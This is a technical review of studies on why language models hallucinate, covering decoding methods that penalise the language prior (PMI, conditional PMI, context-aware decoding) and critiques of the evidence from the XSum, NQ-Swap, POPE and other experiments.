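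The penalty, which subtracts the logarithm of p(T), can also reward bad grammar, because garbled sentences have a low p(T) too. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the first few words of a reply. These largely determine the rest, and ungrammatical stretches tended to come later. On Twitter conversations, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86, and the number of different two-word sequences per word of output from 0.107 to 0.175. A variant that produced a list of candidates and reranked them using p(S | T) reached 5.22 and 0.270.

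None of this measures whether the replies are true. A chatbot has no name, so "I don't know" is arguably a more honest reply than "My name is Robert". Penalising common text can make a model more specific without making it more accurate, and the same risk applies when the formula is used to reduce hallucination.

### A penalty that depends on entropy

Van der Poel and colleagues applied the formula to summarisation, but only when the model was uncertain. Researchers had found that models in other language tasks give too much probability to frequent tokens, especially on kinds of example they have rarely seen. A summariser might do the same when it is unsure how to continue. If so, the penalty is needed only then, and leaving it off elsewhere should help keep the summary grammatical.

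Their method, conditional PMI decoding, gives each possible next token y the score

score(y) = log p(y | x, previous tokens) − λ · 1{H ≥ τ} · log p(y | previous tokens)

Here x is the source and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The factor 1{H ≥ τ} is 1 when H is at least the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the program subtracts λ times the log prior from the ordinary log probability only when H is at least τ. The prior comes from a separate language model trained on the same news articles and their summaries. Beam search then runs as usual on these scores.

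The prior is in effect the average prediction over all the articles that might have come with the words so far. A model that can extract nothing useful from the article can't predict any better than this average, so falling back on it isn't obviously a malfunction.

The following example uses invented numbers. An article describes a plan to dredge a harbour, and the summary so far reads "The port's owners have announced plans to". Three possible next tokens are "build", which is common in such sentences, "dredge", which is specific to this source, and "yodel", which is rare and irrelevant.

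| Token | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Log probability | Full PMI (λ = 1) | Score with λ = 0.656 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| build | 0.30 | 0.25 | **−1.20** | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| dredge | 0.25 | 0.001 | −1.39 | 5.52 | **3.15** |
| yodel | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | **6.91** | 2.16 |

Suppose another 449 tokens, none as rare as "yodel", share the remaining probability at 0.001 each. The entropy is then 3.82 nats, which is above the 3.60 threshold used below, so the penalty applies. Ranking by log probability alone would select "build". Ranking by full PMI would select "yodel", because PMI depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be a thousand even when both are tiny. With λ = 0.656, the program selects "dredge", as it would with any λ between about 0.03 and 0.80.

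Since PMI doesn't measure support, "dredge" might also win if the article said that the owners had ruled out dredging.

### The XSum experiment

The experiment used XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each paired with a journalist's introductory sentence as its summary. One summariser was a transformer trained only on XSum, and the other was BART, which was pretrained on a large body of general text and then trained on XSum. For 500 of the articles, Maynez and colleagues had already asked people to mark which parts of the summary the article did not support. Van der Poel and colleagues ran both models over these summaries and recorded the entropy at each token.

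| Tokens in the human-written summary | Average entropy, XSum-only model | Average entropy, BART |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3.69 | 2.39 |
| First token of an unsupported span | 4.20 | 3.11 |
| Later tokens of an unsupported span | 3.74 | 2.45 |

Entropy was higher at the start of an unsupported span than in supported text, by 0.51 nats for one model and 0.72 nats for the other. Both differences were much larger than the standard errors. Later in the span, entropy fell almost to the level of supported text.

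The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. The table above follows the main text, but a table in the appendix swaps the two models. For one of the models, the appendix also gives an average of 3.69 for all unsupported tokens and 3.81 for supported ones. The average for all unsupported tokens has to lie between the averages for the first (4.20) and later (3.74) unsupported tokens. Only 3.81 is in that range, so these two rows are probably swapped as well.

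The main text is probably also right about which model had which entropy. If a model's probabilities are roughly accurate, its average entropy should be close to the average negative log probability of the words that actually follow. For supported tokens, the average negative log probability was 3.58 for the XSum-only model and 2.15 for BART. These values are much closer to the main text's entropies of 3.69 and 2.39 than to the same two entropies swapped.

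Van der Poel and colleagues then rescored the human-written summaries with conditional PMI. The next table shows the average change in a token's score.

| Tokens in the human-written summary | XSum-only model | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| First token of an unsupported span | −0.55 | −0.13 |
| Later tokens of an unsupported span | −0.50 | −0.07 |

Scores fell more for the first unsupported tokens than for supported ones. If the scores are read as log probabilities, the probability of these unsupported tokens relative to supported ones fell by about 18% for the XSum-only model (e^−0.20 is 0.82) and by 6% for BART. Under BART, scores for later unsupported tokens fell no more than those for supported tokens.

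The drop in scores is odd because a log prior is never positive, so subtracting a multiple of it should raise a token's score or leave it unchanged. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the scores so that the probabilities added up to 1 again, but they don't describe doing so.

When the models wrote their own summaries, the effect on factuality was small and mixed. In the table below, ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human-written summary, while FACTScore and FactCC automatically estimate how well the source supports the model's summary. Higher is better for all three.

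| Model and method | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum-only model, beam search | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| XSum-only model, conditional PMI | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| BART, beam search | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
| BART, conditional PMI | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

FACTScore rose and FactCC fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its detector was trained for XSum, while FactCC's classifier was trained on a different collection of news summaries. But BART scores lower on FACTScore than the model trained only on XSum, which is surprising because Maynez and colleagues found that pretraining made summaries more faithful. Human evaluation might have resolved the disagreement between the metrics, but van der Poel and colleagues list its absence as a limitation, along with their restriction to English and one dataset.

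In one of their examples, the method helped one model but not another. The article is about a driver who had been drinking and killed a police community support officer on a motorbike. With conditional PMI, BART changed "a man" to "a drink-driver", a detail the article supports. Without conditional PMI, the XSum-only model wrote that a driver was jailed for four years over the death of a man. With it, the model wrote that the crash had killed a couple and the sentence was seven years. The new summary was more specific, but it had the wrong number of victims.

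### Limits of the evidence

The main weakness is that journalists wrote the annotated summaries. According to Maynez and colleagues, 76.9% of these reference summaries contain something the article does not support, usually background the journalist knew. When the models' entropy rose at this unsupported content, they were predicting the next word of a journalist's sentence, not hallucinating. The high entropy may only mean that the article contained little information about that word.

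The models did not favour the unsupported words, either. The average log probability of a first unsupported token was −5.62 for the XSum-only model and −3.48 for BART. These are typical probabilities of 0.4% and 3%, compared with about 3% and 12% for supported tokens. If the models were falling back on common text at these points, that text was usually not what the annotators had marked. A better test would use text written by models, which Maynez and colleagues had also annotated for four summarisers.

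A token's position within a phrase may explain much of the difference in entropy. The first word of a name or date is usually harder to predict than the rest. Van der Poel and colleagues compared the first tokens of unsupported spans with all supported tokens, including the middles of names and words such as "of" and "the". They don't report a comparison with only the first tokens of supported names and dates, which would be fairer.

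They chose λ and τ by searching, on the same 500 examples, for values that gave the first unsupported tokens a low score while keeping ROUGE-L high. The larger fall for those tokens is therefore partly due to the tuning, and might be smaller on new articles.

Even the tuned thresholds separate the two kinds of token poorly. For the XSum-only model, the search settled on λ = 0.131 and τ = 3.56. The average supported token had an entropy of 3.69, so the penalty must have applied to a great deal of sound text. For BART, the values were λ = 0.656 and τ = 3.60, well above the average of 3.11 at the start of an unsupported span, so the penalty probably missed many of the tokens it was meant to catch. (The conditional PMI score that did badly as a detector of false answers used very different settings, so its failure says little about this method.)

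The experiment's most important gap is that it didn't test whether uncertain models fall back on the prior. If they do, their predictions with and without the source should become more alike as entropy rises, and the PMI of the tokens they choose should approach zero. Van der Poel and colleagues point out that both entropy and the prior are easy to compute at every step, but they report only how entropy relates to the start of a hallucination.

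### Later tests of the fallback

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether an uncertain model falls back on common text. They compared the next-token distribution of Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, with the token frequencies in that data. The higher the model's entropy, the smaller the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Some of this decrease is inevitable, because a distribution with nearly all its probability on one token is far from any broad distribution, and flattening alone brings it closer.

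Stolfo and colleagues also found individual neurons that regulate this distance. The one they studied most closely moves the output towards the training frequencies and raises the entropy. It does so by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, so they infer that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. That fits the idea that models rely too heavily on common text, but this neuron makes the model more uncertain by reducing that reliance. The training frequencies also don't depend on context, whereas van der Poel and colleagues' prior depends on the preceding words. The most common tokens are words like "the", which are seldom hallucinations.

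In an earlier study, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined BART's own errors on XSum. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of the model's summaries. About 15% were unsupported by the article but true, and another 15% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. They then estimated the probability of each item given the rest of the summary, with and without the article.

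The false items' probabilities clustered near zero both with and without the article. The low probability with the article fits the link between uncertainty and hallucination, but the low probability without it, the prior, counts against the idea that the model falls back on common text, which should have a high prior. This evidence isn't decisive, because even the most common name has a low prior in a sentence that could name any of a thousand people. If the model did fall back on common text, the invented name should have a higher prior than the alternatives, but Cao and colleagues did not compare them.

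They tested a simple PMI-based rule that marks an item as false if it is missing from the article and is more probable without the article than with it. The rule was right 84.5% of the time, about the same as calling every item true. In their own classifier, removing the prior (the item's probability without the article) lowered the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 81.8 to 80.1, while removing the probability with the article lowered it to 70.3.

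Question answering lets researchers compare a wrong answer with the right one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by its number of links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. The table covers the questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got wrong.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
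|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Share of wrong answers that were distinct | 79% | 82% | 13% |

For birthplaces, ChatGPT repeatedly named the same well-known cities, which is what a fallback on common answers would produce. For film directors, however, the median wrong answer was more obscure than the median right one.

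Across the three sets, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. A wrong answer picked at random would also be more popular about half the time, so only the upper end of that range is good evidence for Ni and colleagues' view that models drift towards familiar names. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared alongside the question's subject in Wikipedia articles more often than the correct answer did. For instance, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. That kind of error comes from an association with the question rather than from a fallback on text that is likely regardless of the input.

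The models also gave many of these wrong answers with high confidence, which fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty causes the fallback. But Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. A model may assign a very low probability to the first token of a name and a very high probability to the rest, and the average would hide that initial uncertainty.

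None of these studies changed how common a piece of text was. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, did, by training models from scratch on artificial sequences. The sequences came in two groups that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One group was between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the rarer prompt the commoner ending, relative to how often it completed the commoner prompt correctly. This rate R followed

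R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of the two frequencies and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore added the same amount to the error rate. Larger models made the mistake more often. Since every training sequence was correct, frequency alone was enough to make the models ignore the part of the prompt that mattered. But Zhang and colleagues varied frequency and not uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that models do this because they are unsure.

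In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created uncertainty by asking models to continue lists after the correct answers ran out, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones tended to invent items. In lists about made-up people, invented items accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for passages copied word for word from the training data and found none. So if uncertain models do fall back on common text, they reproduce common patterns rather than stock passages, at least in these tests.

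The clearest evidence of what uncertain models fall back on comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They identified which multiple-choice questions were unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned it on two versions of the training data. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, while half the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. When tested on new questions, the first model's answers came closer to an even split among all four letters as the subject became less familiar, and the second model's came closer to an even split between B and C.

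The explanation is that a model can reduce its training loss on questions it can't answer by learning one guess for all of them:

P_guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best guess is the mix of target answers for those examples. The model later gives that guess for other questions it can't answer.

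A second experiment used trivia questions to separate this effect from that of overall frequency. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer mainly on unfamiliar questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The phrase was equally common in both sets of training data, so its frequency can't explain the difference.

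This suggests another reading of the XSum results. Most of the journalists' summaries contain details that the article lacks, so a model trained on them may learn to supply a plausible detail whenever the article doesn't determine what comes next. The model would still be falling back on something it learned in training, but because of the examples it imitated rather than how common the words are. Kang and colleagues did not test summarisation. Researchers could test this reading by training two summarisers, one on the original summaries and one on summaries stripped of unsupported details, and comparing what each writes when its entropy is high.

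## Does making a model weigh its source more reduce hallucination?

Models usually hallucinate less when a program makes them weigh the source more, especially when the source contradicts what they learned in training. Several groups have done this without retraining, by changing how the program chooses each token. If hallucination falls when the program suppresses the language prior (what the model would predict without the source), the prior was probably contributing to it. That doesn't show that the prior outweighs the source because the model is uncertain, and in the most direct comparison so far, it often did so when the model was fairly confident. In the experiments below, a hallucination is output that the source does not support, even if it is true.

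### Context-aware decoding

Conditional PMI decoding penalises common text only where entropy is high. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a simpler method, context-aware decoding, which corrects every token. It runs the same model with the source c and again without it, keeping the question or instruction x both times. The new probability of a token y is proportional to

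p(y | c, x, previous tokens) × [p(y | c, x, previous tokens) / p(y | x, previous tokens)]^α

The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the token's PMI, so the method adds α times the PMI to the usual log probability. Collecting terms gives

score(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | c, x, previous tokens) − α log p(y | x, previous tokens)

Dividing Shi and colleagues' score by 1 + α doesn't change the ranking, and it gives van der Poel and colleagues' penalty with λ = α/(1 + α). Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions, so λ is 1/3 for summaries and 1/2 for questions.

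In one example, a document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, the LLaMA model still answers "Two", which was true until 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" and "Three" have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 without the document, and 0.70 and 0.30 with it. The document has made "Three" six times as likely.

| α | Probability of "Two" | Probability of "Three" |
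|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The preferred answer changes when α reaches about 0.40.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on questions where the model's memory conflicts with the source. NQ-Swap replaces the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage with another name, date or number. MemoTrap instructions call for a proverb with the wrong ending, such as "Better late than early". The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match what the altered text calls for.

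| Test | LLaMA 30B, ordinary | LLaMA 30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Altered proverbs | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Unaltered passages | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on altered passages almost quadrupled, which is good evidence that its prior had been overriding the source. It still missed 62% of the answers, so the prior was probably not the only problem. Larger OPT models gained more from the correction on both conflict tests, perhaps because they rely more on memory. FLAN-T5 lost three points on unaltered passages, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its having been trained on those questions.

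In summarisation, all eight models improved on both ROUGE-L and FactKB, a classifier that estimates whether the source supports a summary. For LLaMA 30B on CNN/DailyMail news articles, FactKB rose from 76.8 to 87.8. But these summaries were randomly sampled, and context-aware decoding also makes sampling less random. If the prior were flat, decoding with α = 0.5 would raise each probability to the power 1.5, which favours the most likely tokens. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the prior.

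*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same. It tested the method on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method scored 2.8 points higher than random sampling, averaged over altered and ordinary passages. In a separate run on four models, it scored only 0.7 points higher than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It lowered the average score of two other models, OLMo 2 13B by 8.5 points and Yi 1.5 9B by 3.7.

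### What the correction costs

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the news experiments on eight models, six of them new to the method. With α = 0.3, FactKB rose for all eight on XSum and for six on CNN/DailyMail. Xu also added two tasks in which the summary has to address a question, one built on an encyclopedia of debates (Debatepedia) and one on medical research (PubMedQA). These are the averages over the eight models:

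| α | Debatepedia: FactKB | Debatepedia: ROUGE-L | PubMedQA: FactKB | PubMedQA: ROUGE-L | XSum: FactKB | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 13.8 | 89.1 | 24.0 | 50.1 | 19.7 |
| 0.15 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 90.6 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 19.8 |
| 0.3 | 38.1 | 13.1 | 91.7 | 23.4 | 58.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 13.0 | 93.3 | 23.1 | 58.1 | 19.4 |

On the question-based tasks, estimated support rose with α while overlap with the human-written summaries fell. The lower overlap may not mean lower quality, because Xu suggests that the human summaries in these collections are worded very differently from the source, so a model that stays closer to the source will match them less. The gains varied by model. On PubMedQA, the two FLAN-T5 models scored slightly worse on both FactKB and ROUGE. Because the program runs the model twice, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

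Grammar suffers too if the penalty is strong. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, adapted the idea for chatbots that answer from a document. Their method, PMI-DECODE, scores each token by

(1 − α) log p(y | document, conversation) + α PMI(y; document | conversation)

This simplifies to the log probability with the document minus α times the log probability without it, so their α has the same role as λ. Because full PMI can favour very unlikely words, they limit the program to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of p. The next table shows the effect on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia.

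| α | PMI score, all tokens | Ungrammatical replies, all tokens | PMI score, p = 0.6 | Ungrammatical replies, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0.52 | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 16.5% | 0.58 | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 54.8% | 0.59 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.34 | not readable English | 0.59 | 12.2% |

The PMI score is a poor test of this method because the decoder maximises nearly the same quantity. Q² provides better evidence, since it turns a reply into questions and checks their answers against the document. With beam search, Q² rose on all three datasets, for example from 0.83 to 0.87 on FaithDial. Human judges, who rated 100 replies from the other two datasets, found that faithfulness improved by about 15%, but the share of replies they considered grammatical fell from 96% to 92% on one dataset and 93% on the other.

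In one example from the test, a user asked about car insurance that had lapsed during military service. The chatbot answered that it had found no relevant information, which looks like a fallback on common text, since that reply occurs in about 1,800 of its training examples. With PMI-DECODE, the same model explained the procedure set out in the document.

Nandwani and colleagues also used PMI to detect unfaithful replies, with an AUROC of 0.91 on 11,059 replies from other chatbots. In Agnimo and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, average PMI had an AUROC of only 0.33. Differences between the tests could explain this gap. Nandwani and colleagues kept the conversation in both runs of the model, while Agnimo and colleagues removed the whole prompt. The chatbot test also counted generic replies as unfaithful, and their low PMI makes them easy to recognise. A separate small model calculated the probabilities,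 so the score measures how closely a reply is tied to the document rather than how much the chatbot relied on it.

### The topic of the source as the default

It may be better to subtract a language prior that reflects the source's topic than one that ignores the source entirely. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, suggest that an article's topic prompts a model to write what is usual for that topic, at the expense of the article's details. They therefore compare each token's probability given the article with its probability given only the topic.

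Suppose "striker" has a probability of 0.06 given a particular match report, 0.05 given only that the topic is football, and 0.001 given neither. Ordinary PMI is ln(0.06/0.001), or 4.1 nats, which suggests the word is highly specific to the report. Domain-conditional PMI is only ln(0.06/0.05), or 0.18 nats, because nearly any football report would make the word about as likely. The two should differ most at the start of a summary, before the preceding words have made the topic clear.

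Chae and colleagues report that penalising a topic's usual text made XSum summaries more faithful and more relevant to the source. This supports their hypothesis, because the penalty should do little good if that text weren't misleading the model. The model might still be falling back on text that is common overall, since much of what is common within a topic is common elsewhere too. But falling back on the topic's usual text would fit the wrong answers that Ni and colleagues found, many of which were closely associated with the subject of the question.

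### Raising the source instead of lowering the prior

A program can also favour the source without changing the prior. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus, another increases the bonus when the source changes the model's predictions more, and a third gives a larger bonus to the source words that seem most relevant at each step. The table compares the fixed bonus with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, which adjusts α to the difference between the predictions with and without the source.

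| Model | XSum, FactKB: context-aware | XSum, FactKB: AdaCAD | XSum, FactKB: fixed bonus | Altered passages, % correct: context-aware | Altered passages, % correct: AdaCAD | Altered passages, % correct: fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 29.2 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 36.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.9 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 74.2 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 86.5 | 34.9 |

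On altered passages, subtracting the prior worked much better than adding a bonus to the source's words, as expected if the wrong answers came from the model's memory. On summaries, the bonus worked better. This weakens the case that the prior causes errors in summaries, because a summary that reuses more of the article's words will usually be better supported, whatever caused the errors. A classifier such as FactKB may also give copied wording higher scores.

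### Language priors in image models

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, applied the context-aware formula to models that answer questions about images, with the image in place of the document. One version sets α to 1. The other varies it between 0.8 and 1.6, raising it when the predictions with and without the image are more alike. They tested both on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On the hardest questions about one collection of images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.7% with the fixed α and to 81.2% with the variable α. In another test, the correction removed a suitcase and a truck that the model had wrongly included in its description of a street scene with a taxi. Such errors look like Chae and colleagues' topic effect, since suitcases and trucks often appear with taxis.

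The baseline was again random sampling, and the correction again made the choice less random. On POPE, the average entropy fell from 0.65 to 0.47 with the fixed correction and 0.38 with the variable one. The method can also make a model miss more of the objects that are present, which accuracy alone doesn't show. For InstructBLIP 7B, setting α to 1 raised the share of "yes" answers that were right from 82% to 97% but lowered the share of present objects that the model recognised from 79% to 74%. With α at 3, these figures were 98% and 69%.

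Part of the argument for NoLan is true by definition. Its appendix defines hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image, which means low mutual information between answer y and image v for a given question x. It then uses the identity

I(y; v | x) = E_v D_KL(p(y | v, x) ‖ p(y | x))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E_v an average over images. By this definition, a small divergence has to mean hallucination. But a model that relies on its prior to say that a banana is yellow, and is right, would be hallucinating, while one that mistakes a smudge for a bird would not.

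Ren and colleagues also made a non-circular comparison by dividing LLaVA's POPE answers into right and wrong ones. The average divergence was 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were closer to what the model would have predicted without the image, as the fallback explanation implies. This is close to the test that the XSum experiment lacked, but it relates the prior to error without measuring uncertainty.

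Their other main finding is much weaker than it looks. They checked whether LLaVA's vision component could recognise the objects in the questions that the full model got wrong. It was right 83% of the time, and they concluded that the language component was mostly to blame. But the precision and recall they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so always answering "yes" would have done almost as well. The same figures imply that most of these "hallucinations" were objects the full model had overlooked, and that the vision component wrongly reported about 85% of the absent objects as present.

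### Is uncertainty the trigger?

These gains show that the prior can do harm, but they can't show when it does, because the correction applies everywhere. The adaptive versions don't establish this either. NoLan corrects more when the source has little effect on the predictions, while one version of Context-Fidelity Boosting corrects more when the effect is large. Both have reported gains, and neither differs much from its fixed version. At the average divergences for right and wrong answers, NoLan's formula gives an α of about 1.45 and 1.59, so it hardly adapts. *DeCoRe* (2024), a related method, sets its correction strength equal to the next-token entropy, which assumes the link with uncertainty without testing it.

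A better test would apply the correction only where the model is uncertain and compare the result with applying it everywhere. Van der Poel and colleagues ran part of this test. Full PMI at every token lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%, while applying the penalty only at high entropy lowered it by 0.977%. But ROUGE-L doesn't measure hallucination, and applying the penalty to fewer tokens at random might also have reduced the drop.

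*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared selective and constant correction on question answering. With the paper's settings, the selective method uses ordinary decoding for some tokens and context-aware decoding for the rest. On unaltered questions, FLAN-T5 3B answered 46.0% correctly with ordinary decoding, 38.9% with constant correction and 48.8% with selective correction. The selective method detects conflict between the source and the model's memory by looking for tokens whose log probability with the source is inconsistent with the model's entropy without it. This is not a threshold for uncertainty, since the method could detect a conflict even when the model is certain both with and without the source. The advantage of selective correction may not be general, because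 the two methods scored almost the same in Lee and colleagues' test.

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They let each model answer normally, then replaced some answers with ones from context-aware decoding. The three selective rules in the table replaced the same number of answers, so they differ only in which answers they replaced. The figures are changes in F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

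| Answers replaced | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | +5.5 | −2.1 |
| Those with the lowest probability | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Those whose probability gained least from the passage | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Those that do not appear in the passage | +5.9 | +1.3 |

About 30% of the answers to altered passages did not appear in the passage. Replacing the least probable 30% of answers gave 4.2 points, compared with about 1.7 expected from replacing 30% at random, so suppressing the prior helped most where the model was unsure. This is the best evidence here for linking uncertainty to the prior, but any correction will change an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one, whatever made the model uncertain.

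The same experiment shows that a model's prior can override the passage even when the model is confident. Some of the models' answers repeated the name or date from the original, unaltered passage, so they must have come from memory. Selecting low-probability answers caught only a little over half of these, because the models were too confident in the rest. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar overlap between the entropy of right and wrong answers. When models answered from a passage, normalised entropy averaged 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for right ones, and many right answers had high entropy.

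### When the source is wrong, irrelevant or incomplete

On NQ-Swap's altered passages, models score higher for faithfulness by repeating errors, which makes their answers less factual. One passage dates most of Ireland's departure from the United Kingdom to 1971. Qwen3 8B gave the true date, 1922, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to 1971, which is scored as correct. In the World Cup example, the document was right and the model's memory was out of date. The formula treats both cases the same way because it has no term for the source's reliability.

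Context-aware decoding can also introduce errors when the source and the model's memory are both right. A passage about the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team mentions its "two longest winning streaks" and gives the longest as 111 games. Asked for the number of consecutive wins, Qwen3 8B correctly answered 111, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "two". Suppose "111" had a probability of 0.60 with the passage and 0.80 without it, and "two" had the remaining probability in each case. With α = 1, the probability of "111" falls to 0.36, because "111" was already likely without the passage and the passage made "two" more likely. Lee and colleagues found that the losses on ordinary passages were larger when the model gave its answer a higher probability without the passage.

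Irrelevant text can remove most of the method's benefit. When Lee and colleagues added the passages from four other questions, its average gain over ordinary sampling fell from 2.8 points to 0.3. Shi and colleagues point out that the correction has no effect if the source has no bearing on the next token, because the predictions are the same with and without the source. In practice, irrelevant text can still change a model's predictions, and the correction amplifies any change, including changes unrelated to the question.

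The experiments provide less evidence about sources that lack the answer, because nearly all the question-answering tests use passages that contain one. In the insurance example, penalising the stock reply helped because the document covered the case. If it hadn't, the stock reply would have been right, and the penalty would have made the chatbot less likely to give it. Nandwani and colleagues also found that their method couldn't respond properly to "Hello!", which requires no document.

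*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) examines decoding methods that let a model decline to answer. One baseline in the paper extends an earlier technique, adaptive contrastive decoding, which combines predictions from memory and from the source, by adding a prediction from a prompt for abstaining. The source and abstention predictions each get a weight of 1 minus their share of the three predictions' total entropy. If the entropies are 2 nats for memory, 2 for the source and 0.5 for abstaining, the source gets a weight of 0.56 and abstaining 0.89. This rule can still fail when a document is misleading, because a document that makes the model sure of a wrong answer lowers the entropy of the source's prediction and so raises its weight.

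## How much evidence does a model need before its answer can be trusted?

Making an unlikely answer probable takes a minimum amount of information, which is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate when the prompt's evidence provides too little information, and they use the minimum to decide when a model should answer. Their experiments show that supporting evidence reduces hallucination and that the order of the evidence can change an answer, but not that the rule works when the correct answer isn't yet known. In the experiments below, a hallucination is an answer that fails a check against the correct one.

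### The cost of an unlikely answer

Chlon and colleagues reduce each question to two outcomes, such as whether the evidence supports a claim or refutes it. A Bernoulli distribution, written Ber(p), gives one outcome the probability p and the other 1 − p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions is

KL(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q)) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between a new distribution p and the original distribution q is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. It is a weighted sum of log ratios, ln(p/q), each with the same form as pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.95 and the wrong answer's falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The log ratios are ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.25 nats and ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89 nats. Weighting them by 0.95 and 0.05 and adding gives 1.99 nats. Reaching 0.95 takes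 0.96 nats from a starting probability of 0.30 and 3.52 nats from 0.02.

The reason the cost keeps rising is clearer if the formula is rearranged:

KL = p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the target distribution, which is 0.20 nats for a target of 0.95. When q is small, the middle term almost vanishes, so the cost grows in proportion to ln(1/q). Each halving of q adds about 0.66 nats, and an answer that starts at one in a million costs 12.9 nats. (The paper's approximation for rare answers omits H(p), so it is 0.20 nats too high for this target.)

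To apply this to a model, Chlon and colleagues take account of the order of the evidence. They write P for a reference distribution, which represents the truth, and S_π for the model's prediction when the evidence is in order π. If P gives an outcome the probability p, and the model gives it an average of q̄ over all orders, then

average over π of KL(P ‖ S_π) ≥ KL(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q̄))

They call the left side the information budget. The inequality follows from two standard facts: averaging the predictions first can't increase the divergence, and neither can merging many outcomes into two.

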